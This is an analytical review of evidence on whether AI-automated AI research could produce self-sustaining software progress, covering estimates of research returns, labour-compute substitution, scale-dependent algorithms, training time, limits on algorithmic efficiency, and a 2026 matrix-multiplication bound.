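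The model also omits factors that could change its answer in either direction. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which might be a severe bottleneck. But it also treats AI that chooses research directions better than any human as only a gain in efficiency on that task, and it doesn't cover the case where AI automates research completely.

The 49 percent figure depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24 percent. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

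Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. One of Tadepalli's four sources estimates that progress that does not depend on larger training runs is only about 9 percent a year. Using that figure alone would cut the efficiency returns to about 0.1. Another source estimates 3.2-fold progress a year, based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions. That figure gives efficiency returns of about 1.4.

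Tadepalli's estimate falls among others for the returns to software research:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the efficiency of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Forethought, computer vision with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language modeling is the most relevant of these fields, but researchers' stock of chips also grew enormously while they were improving the models. Together, the estimates make an r near or somewhat above 1 plausible, but they cannot establish whether r would be above or below 1 with a fixed stock of chips.

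### What a more capable model adds to research

A more direct approach is to ask how much each improvement in AI helps with the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write the condition as a product of three responses:

(efficiency to research effort) × (research effort to capability) × (capability to efficiency) > 1

Each factor is the strength of one link in the loop. The strength of the link from research effort to efficiency is estimated by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. Efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, so the estimate is about 1.

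The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score of AI capability. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, if better software helps as much as more computing power does. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points must more than double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's models, differ by one point.

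Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Studies from that time did not show that AI clearly helped engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

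This is a rough estimate rather than a measurement of the loop, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed a similar staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, Anthropic's framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. Engineers' productivity gains also overstate the increase in total research effort, because research needs computing power as well as labour.

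Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Doubling output over the same 16 points would be a gain of about 4 percent a point.

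The more serious problem is that 9 percent is an average over more than a year. If AI gave researchers almost no help at first, most of the gain must have come later. For example, if the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the gain per point has been rising. Their calculation suggests that AI progress was not self-sustaining over the period as a whole, but doesn't rule out that progress had become self-sustaining by the end.

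They also point to signs that the loop is getting stronger. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that went to running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI found the agents worth the computing power, but it also means that research inputs were growing much faster, so efficiency would have to rise correspondingly more to show a high r.

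### The pace of research in 2026

The most detailed study of whether AI is speeding up AI research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, but Anthropic used its right to redact confidential information to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

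METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

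METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. New methods can speed up progress without help from AI. According to Epoch AI, an earlier acceleration on several benchmarks coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, when companies also began to use much more reinforcement learning and inference compute.

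If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in pace, Anthropic was progressing roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI's help. That figure could be right even though its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. In Forethought's model, a fourfold rise in research labour speeds up software progress only about 1.5 times, because researchers duplicate work and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed.

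The doubling shows that AI labour can already speed up research considerably, but not that r is above 1. A company with a fixed stock of chips and an r of 0.8 could also see its progress double in speed, then gradually slow down. In Jones's equation, extra labour raises the pace immediately, whatever β is. The effect of β appears only later, as researchers use up the easier ideas. To measure that effect, METR would have to follow the pace for longer and separate out the effects of growing staff and computing power.

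The acceleration was large enough to raise doubts about Anthropic's safety assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of dangerous automated research.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published a history of its models' pretraining loss on the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before any further training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the previous four years. Under the usual scaling laws, progress on this measure should slow, because each further reduction takes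 a larger increase in computing power.

That makes better software a likely cause, although larger training runs also reduce the loss. The result is evidence against forecasts that assume software will keep improving at its old rate, including Tadepalli's figure of 2.5-fold a year. But r also depends on research inputs, and OpenAI had greatly increased its use of coding agents. The simple ratio of growth rates is also valid only when both rates are steady. After such a sudden change, researchers need to know how quickly the extra effort produced results and how the gains changed afterwards.

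Evidence from Google DeepMind was less clear. According to a Decrypt report in October 2026, the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had been rising steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed some human direction or work. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in its organization. In an interview reported by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, said recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

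These statements could both be true. AI may have started to help more after the period the October report covers. It may also have contributed to each new model without raising the overall pace, because improvements were getting harder to find. Steady progress despite rapidly growing AI labour would be evidence for a low r, but estimating r would also require knowing how much Google's staff and computing power had grown. The October report does show that automating most of the coding does not necessarily make research faster.

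### The case for diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that self-improvement is unlikely to keep accelerating because good ideas get harder to find. For example, he notes that sustaining the steady doubling of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. If AI research is similar, he argues, each generation of AI will have a harder problem than the last, and its greater ability may not make up for the added difficulty.

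The chip figures show that β is above zero, which rules out the simplest version of Good's argument, in which every improvement is as easy as the last. But they are compatible with an r well above 1. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so transistor counts doubled roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If each new generation of chips had doubled the number of researchers working on the next, progress would have accelerated until some other delay, such as the time needed to build factories, limited it.

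Whether this reply holds depends on the field. The central estimate for computer chess is 0.83, and Forethought expects returns in most fields to be worse than in software. Past research shows that returns diminish almost everywhere, so Thorstad is right that the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts an explosion. The disagreement is about whether returns diminish slowly enough for growing AI labour to overcome them.

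Thorstad also argues that the slowest part of a process can hold back the rest. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes 1.98 times as efficient, and further improvements to the same process can't raise that figure above 2. Progress that looked self-sustaining would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process as well.

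AI companies would have a strong incentive to work on whatever was holding them back, and AI labour could help. Whether that help is enough depends on the kind of work the bottleneck requires. AI does best at work whose results computers can check quickly and with few resources, such as making existing programs run faster. Designs for fundamentally better types of model take longer to test. A similar model by Cunningham and Manish Shetty compares research ideas to apples on a tree. AI quickly picks all the apples within its reach, and more AI labour is of little use until AI can reach higher. This is another form of Tadepalli's capability condition.

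Naam's evidence on how fast AI's reach is growing is that the time horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own work were far shorter than those he extrapolated from METR's benchmark. METR's *Notes* give another reason to distrust benchmarks. About half of the program changes by recent AI agents that passed an automatic test would not have met the maintainers' standards.

A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would not weaken the case for acceleration. If AI's real time horizon were much shorter but doubled just as often, the capability returns in Tadepalli's model would be the same. Slower growth would matter, and OpenAI's internal horizon did grow more slowly, but Naam examined only a few months at one company, which is too short a period to establish a trend. If slow growth on real work continued, capability could become the limiting factor instead of efficiency.

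Returns may also get worse as software improves. Forethought assumes that r falls steadily with each improvement and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. Starting from its middle estimate of 1.2, progress would stop accelerating once r had fallen by a sixth, to 1. On that assumption, acceleration would end after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and the remaining doublings would come at a declining pace.

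## Whether finding better algorithms takes more computing power

Estimates of r come from years when AI companies' stocks of chips kept growing. If some of the progress in those years depended on the extra experiments that the new chips made possible, a company that automates its research on a fixed stock of chips will gain less than one would predict from r, because its AI researchers will have more ideas than they can test.

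### How far labour can replace compute

Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well extra research labour makes up for a shortage of compute. Economists usually work with a formula in which σ stays constant:

research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour. Both start at 1, and the two coefficients of ½ give them equal weight. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.) Suppose AI raises research labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed.

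| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of zero, every unit of research needs a fixed amount of each input, so the new researchers add nothing. At 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Output stays below 2 no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they become. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

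Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derived the conditions under which self-improvement accelerates on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, above 2 with the equal weights used here. If σ is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a fixed staff of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

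An elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration but still allows a large jump in speed. At 0.83, research could run up to 32 times as fast before the shortage of compute stopped further speed-up.

### Two answers from the same budgets

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek split their budgets between computing power and researchers from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over this period, and a company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher. The elasticity σ measures the size of that response. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to salaries and the company uses ten times as much per researcher, σ is 1. If it uses 100 times as much, σ is 2.

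The companies responded strongly, and the estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34). That makes labour and compute good substitutes. By the formula above, 100 times the labour would raise research output 35-fold.

But researchers may need experiments of a certain size rather than a certain number of operations. As leading models grow, a realistic test of a new idea takes more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore built a second model, which measures compute by the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. Each operation had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which they would do as its price rose only if they couldn't easily manage with less of it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative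 elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The second estimate rests on very weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so the data cannot show how a company copes with fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu accept that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

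OpenAI's research compute probably grew relative to the size of its final training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, although the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5. OpenAI could therefore run more experiments the size of GPT-5's final training run than before.

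The first estimate has problems too. Its staff counts don't separate researchers from other employees, many of its salaries come from job advertisements, and it covers only four companies. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group, whose paper describes their findings as inconclusive.

### Doing more with the same chips

Tom Davidson had answered the compute objection a few months before these estimates appeared, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even unlimited AI labour could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Other economic estimates Davidson considers imply limits between twofold and 100-fold.

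He gives several reasons for not applying such figures to AI. Economists typically measured them where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its typical one.

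Davidson also points out that researchers can run more experiments even with a fixed stock of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Researchers can also test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate, stop failing experiments early, and think harder about which experiments to run.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs help researchers find better algorithms. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because they raise the standard for a leading model by as much as they increase what researchers can do with a given amount of computing power. Whitfill and Wu's second model makes this assumption. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of frontier-sized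 experiments that the world could run therefore fell, and if these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is much weaker evidence that labour could replace compute altogether, because total compute for experiments grew throughout that decade.

Davidson gives more weight to the argument that there are several possible routes to superintelligence, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to prevent it. For example, companies might make a lot of progress by writing better programs around a finished model, and this work may need few large experiments.

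His best guess for the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, mainly because lower values imply speed limits that he and the AI researchers he consulted find implausible. This range rests on judgement about what clever researchers could do rather than on measurement. He also argues that the exact value matters little in the early stages. But in the formula above, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output 32-fold at an elasticity of 1 and only tenfold at 0.83, so limited compute would already have reduced the company's possible speed-up by two-thirds.

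Allowing for this bottleneck, he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion. He defined this as effective training compute growing by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year, without more hardware.

### How companies could test it

AI companies could measure the elasticity much better than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Using AI agents as the extra labour would make this cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

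The survey would probably not settle the question, because doubling labour is too small a change. In the formula above, twice the labour raises output by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 46 percent if it is 2. Managers are unlikely to judge their teams' prospects that finely. With ten times the labour, output rises to 1.8, 3.2 and 4.3 times the original. Companies can hardly hire ten times as many people for a trial, but they could give a team that much more AI labour.

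In July 2026 METR reported on a similar, small-scale test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model on which human programmers compete. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human programmers' returns fell much more slowly, with each 1 percent gain in speed costing roughly $2,500. The agents' budget covered experiments as well as inference, so they seem to have run out of good ideas rather than computing power. This was a single run on one small problem, but it shows why a test has to vary labour and compute separately, since a plateau could otherwise come from a shortage of either.

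### Algorithms that need large training runs

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, and some algorithms bring large gains only in large runs. Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the algorithms responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

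Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same score. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the standard kind of network for text before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other untested changes, they could explain only a 76-fold gain at this scale.

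Most of the remainder seems to depend on scale. When they trained LSTMs and transformers (the design behind today's language models) at a range of sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable 2023 model, they estimated that switching to transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of about 350. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and training text cut it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold reduction.

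On this account, much of the progress in algorithms up to 2023 came from using a 2017 invention in ever larger training runs. Compute budgets for notable models were growing about fourfold a year. Efficiency improved about 2.1-fold a year at the larger scale and less than 1.5-fold at the smaller one.

The measured rate also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same modern design. The efficiency of these models rises by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

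The 350-fold figure extrapolates far beyond the study's largest model, which had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so a small error in how fast the LSTM improves with scale would change the figure greatly. Perhaps nobody has found the best way to train large LSTMs, because researchers had moved on from them. The study also ends in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

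Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this effect makes r look too high but expects the error to be small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But with a fixed supply of chips, the company could not have enlarged the training run. To correct for this, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ operations, then estimate how many operations the old algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10²⁵, efficiency has risen only 2.5-fold.

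Davidson thinks AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. Estimates that compare models many years apart would need a larger correction. Even a modest correction can matter when r is close to the threshold. In his example, the correction lowers r by 24 percent, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91.

Scale also affects how well small experiments can replace large ones. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, an algorithm that helps mainly at large scale will look unimpressive in a small trial, so researchers may drop it. Yet they detected the transformer's growing advantage using very small models, by measuring how the advantage changed with model size instead of testing at a single size. Small experiments can therefore reveal at least some of these algorithms. However, researchers screening thousands of untried ideas would not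 know in advance which design wins, as Gundlach and colleagues did.

### When algorithms outgrow the training run

Researchers usually assume that algorithms and training compute multiply each other, so that capability C equals A × T. Here A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. To show how far wrong this could be, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

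C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose T is 10, in arbitrary units. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, leaves capability at 100, because the training run is too small to benefit from the better algorithms. If the company then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400.

In a world like this, self-improvement on a fixed supply of chips would work normally for a while and then stop. AI systems would keep discovering better training algorithms, but these would no longer produce more capable successors, even if r were high. The systems could still come to need less computing power to run, which would allow more copies of them.

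Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that AI works this way. They point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. A company that expects its next training run to be several times larger has little reason to look for methods that work especially well in small ones. It also has little reason to look for algorithms that need far more compute than it will have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have to look for methods that get better results from runs of the same size, as some university laboratories already do.

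There is some evidence that such methods exist. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this gain did not come from the switch to transformers that dominates Gundlach and colleagues' results. Because the target stayed the same, the training runs that reached it became smaller. Progress at small scale may have been slow before 2023 partly because few people were pursuing it.

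### How companies divide their compute

AI companies use most of their research compute to find out what works, judging by OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending that year went to final training runs, by working out what those runs cost and comparing that with reports of the company's total spending. Epoch AI notes that the other 90 percent, often described as experiments, also covers basic research and the generation of synthetic training data.

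Such a large share suggests that additional compute is valuable to researchers now. A company that spends sensibly will move money from staff to compute until an extra dollar produces the same progress in either place. But the share only shows what a small change in compute would do with roughly the present number of researchers, not how research would go with a thousand times as much labour.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in their final training runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026) on LessWrong, this total includes reinforcement learning.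 A commenter there adds that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

These numbers are small compared with earlier forecasts. The compute in leading training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and GPT-4's run in 2023 used a little over 10²⁵ operations. At the same growth rate, leading runs would have reached roughly 10²⁷ operations by 2026. Most Claude models used less than a tenth of that. Any limit that the size of training runs places on algorithmic progress had not yet stopped it at this scale.

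Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent, because a company may need many experiments to find an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for its final run. His figures show that capability can rise quickly without a matching rise in the size of final runs, but not that it can rise quickly without a growing supply of chips for research.

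Growth in that supply may also help explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026) replies in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute matters too. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments.

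Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling both inputs doubles that speed, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46 percent. After allowing for extra research compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The exact share depends on how many chips Anthropic added for research.

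Greenblatt's model multiplies labour by compute, each raised to a power, so its elasticity of substitution is 1. r would then have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate with a fixed stock of chips. An estimate of r that already accounts for the lack of extra compute, as Forethought's does, would not need to be corrected again.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI was making engineers 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of research labour, and progress also depends on compute for experiments.

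Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how AI developers allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs. If companies reported both over several years, outsiders could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant ratio with data.

### Training time

Even if AI researchers could design a better model without experiments, they would still have to train it. Epoch AI notes that a company copying a rival would need perhaps three months for a new training run, even if it learned the method instantly. The elasticity of substitution doesn't capture this delay, because it describes how much research a company can do rather than how soon it can use the results.

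The length of a run depends on how many chips a company assigns to it. At full theoretical speed, the New Carlisle data centre could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations a day. At a more realistic 20 percent of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about eight days on the whole site, or about 83 days on a tenth of it.

Both schedules use the same amount of compute. A company could therefore pause its experiments for eight days to train the model on every chip, then resume them. It would get the new model more than ten weeks earlier without buying any chips or running fewer experiments overall.

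Several things limit this shortcut. Training is a long series of updates, each starting from the result of the last, and beyond some point extra chips don't make an update faster. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to finish its attempts at a task before it can learn from them. If one attempt takes a day, extra chips allow more attempts at once, but each still takes a day. A mistake in the run would also waste the whole site's computing time.

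Experiments also take time. If testing an idea requires ten week-long experiments, each building on the last, it will take ten weeks no matter how many AI researchers there are. They could work on other ideas in the meantime, or find a way to reach the answer in five experiments, but they would still have to wait for each result before designing the next experiment.

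## Limits on better algorithms and on what computation can solve

Waiting for experiments and training runs slows software research, but it doesn't limit how good software can eventually become. Physicists have calculated limits on heat and signal speed, but nobody has derived a comparable limit for AI software as a whole. The best available evidence comes from a rough comparison with human learning and from mathematical proofs about particular algorithms and problems.

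### How much room software has left

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues estimated that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, twice as many as they expected from improving chips until they reach Landauer's limit. The estimate is for training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to train a model to a given level of performance.

One estimate of how much algorithms could improve starts by comparing AI with people. A human lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-6, then a future model, was assumed to be as large a step from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, which meant a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP. If the finished model were about as useful as a brain for each operation it performed, matching human learning efficiency would cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 100,000.

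They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for learning more efficiently than people do. People spend little of their time on focused study, and much of the material they learn from is poor. The brain also has to fit inside a skull, and it evolved through blind search.

The assumed training run now looks far too large. Kaplan reported that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The right-hand column below repeats the calculation with that figure and leaves the other inputs unchanged. The result is not an estimate by Davidson and colleagues.

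| Orders of magnitude | 2025 estimate (10²⁹ FLOP) | Recalculated (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching human learning | 5 | 2 |
| Learning better than a human | 4–12 | 4–12 |
| Total | 9–17 | 6–14 |
| Midpoint | 13 | 10 |

A lower limit on software improvement would shorten any acceleration. On Forethought's central assumptions, progress accelerates for only the first sixth of the doublings left before the limit. If 6 orders of magnitude of improvement remain, software improves tenfold before progress starts to slow. If 10 remain, it improves about 46-fold, and if 14 remain, about 200-fold.

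The estimate of two orders of magnitude for catching up with people is very uncertain, because a 2026 model is not equivalent to one person. It has read far more than anyone could. If people needed a thousand lifetimes to acquire the same knowledge, they would use 10²⁷ FLOP, and the model would already learn more efficiently than they do. People might still be far more efficient at learning a new skill from a few examples. The figure for a human lifetime is uncertain too. Cannell's estimates of the brain's computing rate imply between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP over 32 years, and they leave out the evolution that gave the brain its starting design. Kaplan's figure is an upper limit for most models from one company, and other companies may have used more.

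The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for surpassing human learning are even less certain, and they make up most of the total. One possible saving comes from the fact that people spend only part of their time studying. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has about 175,000 waking hours in 30 years. If learning a profession took 10,000 of them, skipping the rest would save a factor of about 17, or just over one order of magnitude. But a machine could not skip all the other hours, because people use them to learn language and how the physical world works. Savings from different sources may also overlap, as past improvements did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. But Davidson and colleagues left out gains beyond training efficiency, such as running finished models with less computation, so the true total could be higher.

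In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a theoretically perfect learner called AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to shorter ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By Hutter's definition of intelligence, nothing can do better on average. But no computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs and work out which of them ever produce an answer. Hutter's computable version considers only programs up to a chosen length, and each extra bit of length doubles the computation. For programs of 100 bits, it would have to consider about 10³⁰ of them before every action. AIXI therefore shows that intelligence, defined this way, has a maximum, but not how close a practical machine could come to it.

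### Proven floors for particular algorithms

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove that every algorithm needs at least a certain number of steps. In November 2026, OpenAI's AI systems proved such minimums for two of the most common calculations in computing.

Multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, takes up most of the computation in training and running AI models. The ordinary method for two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger tables can be cut into four blocks, and using his method on the blocks, and again on the blocks within them, makes the work grow only as about n^2.81. The lowest achievable power is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, and by 2024 mathematicians had proved that it is at most about 2.371. It cannot be below 2, since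 any method has to write out n² answers, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

OpenAI's systems reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4 in October 2026. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave a more elementary proof of the same result that constructs the algorithm explicitly. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave another explicit version. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent cannot be lower, with a version that the proof-checking program Lean can verify.

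*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that if a faster method existed, one could use it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The network would eventually become smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster method cannot exist.

The table shows what each exponent would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring the constant factors that real algorithms add.

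| Method or limit | Exponent | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method | 3 | 1 trillion |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 170 billion |
| Best known in 2024 | 2.371 | 3 billion |
| Proven optimum, 2026 | 2.25 | 1 billion |
| Earlier expectation | 2 | 100 million |

The proof also sets a minimum for each matrix size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For n = 10,000 that is 500 million, a 2,000th of the trillion multiplications the ordinary method uses. The best practical saving is much smaller. According to Maier, the result would not change practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows for very large matrices. It also ignores data movement, which uses far more energy than arithmetic on present chips.

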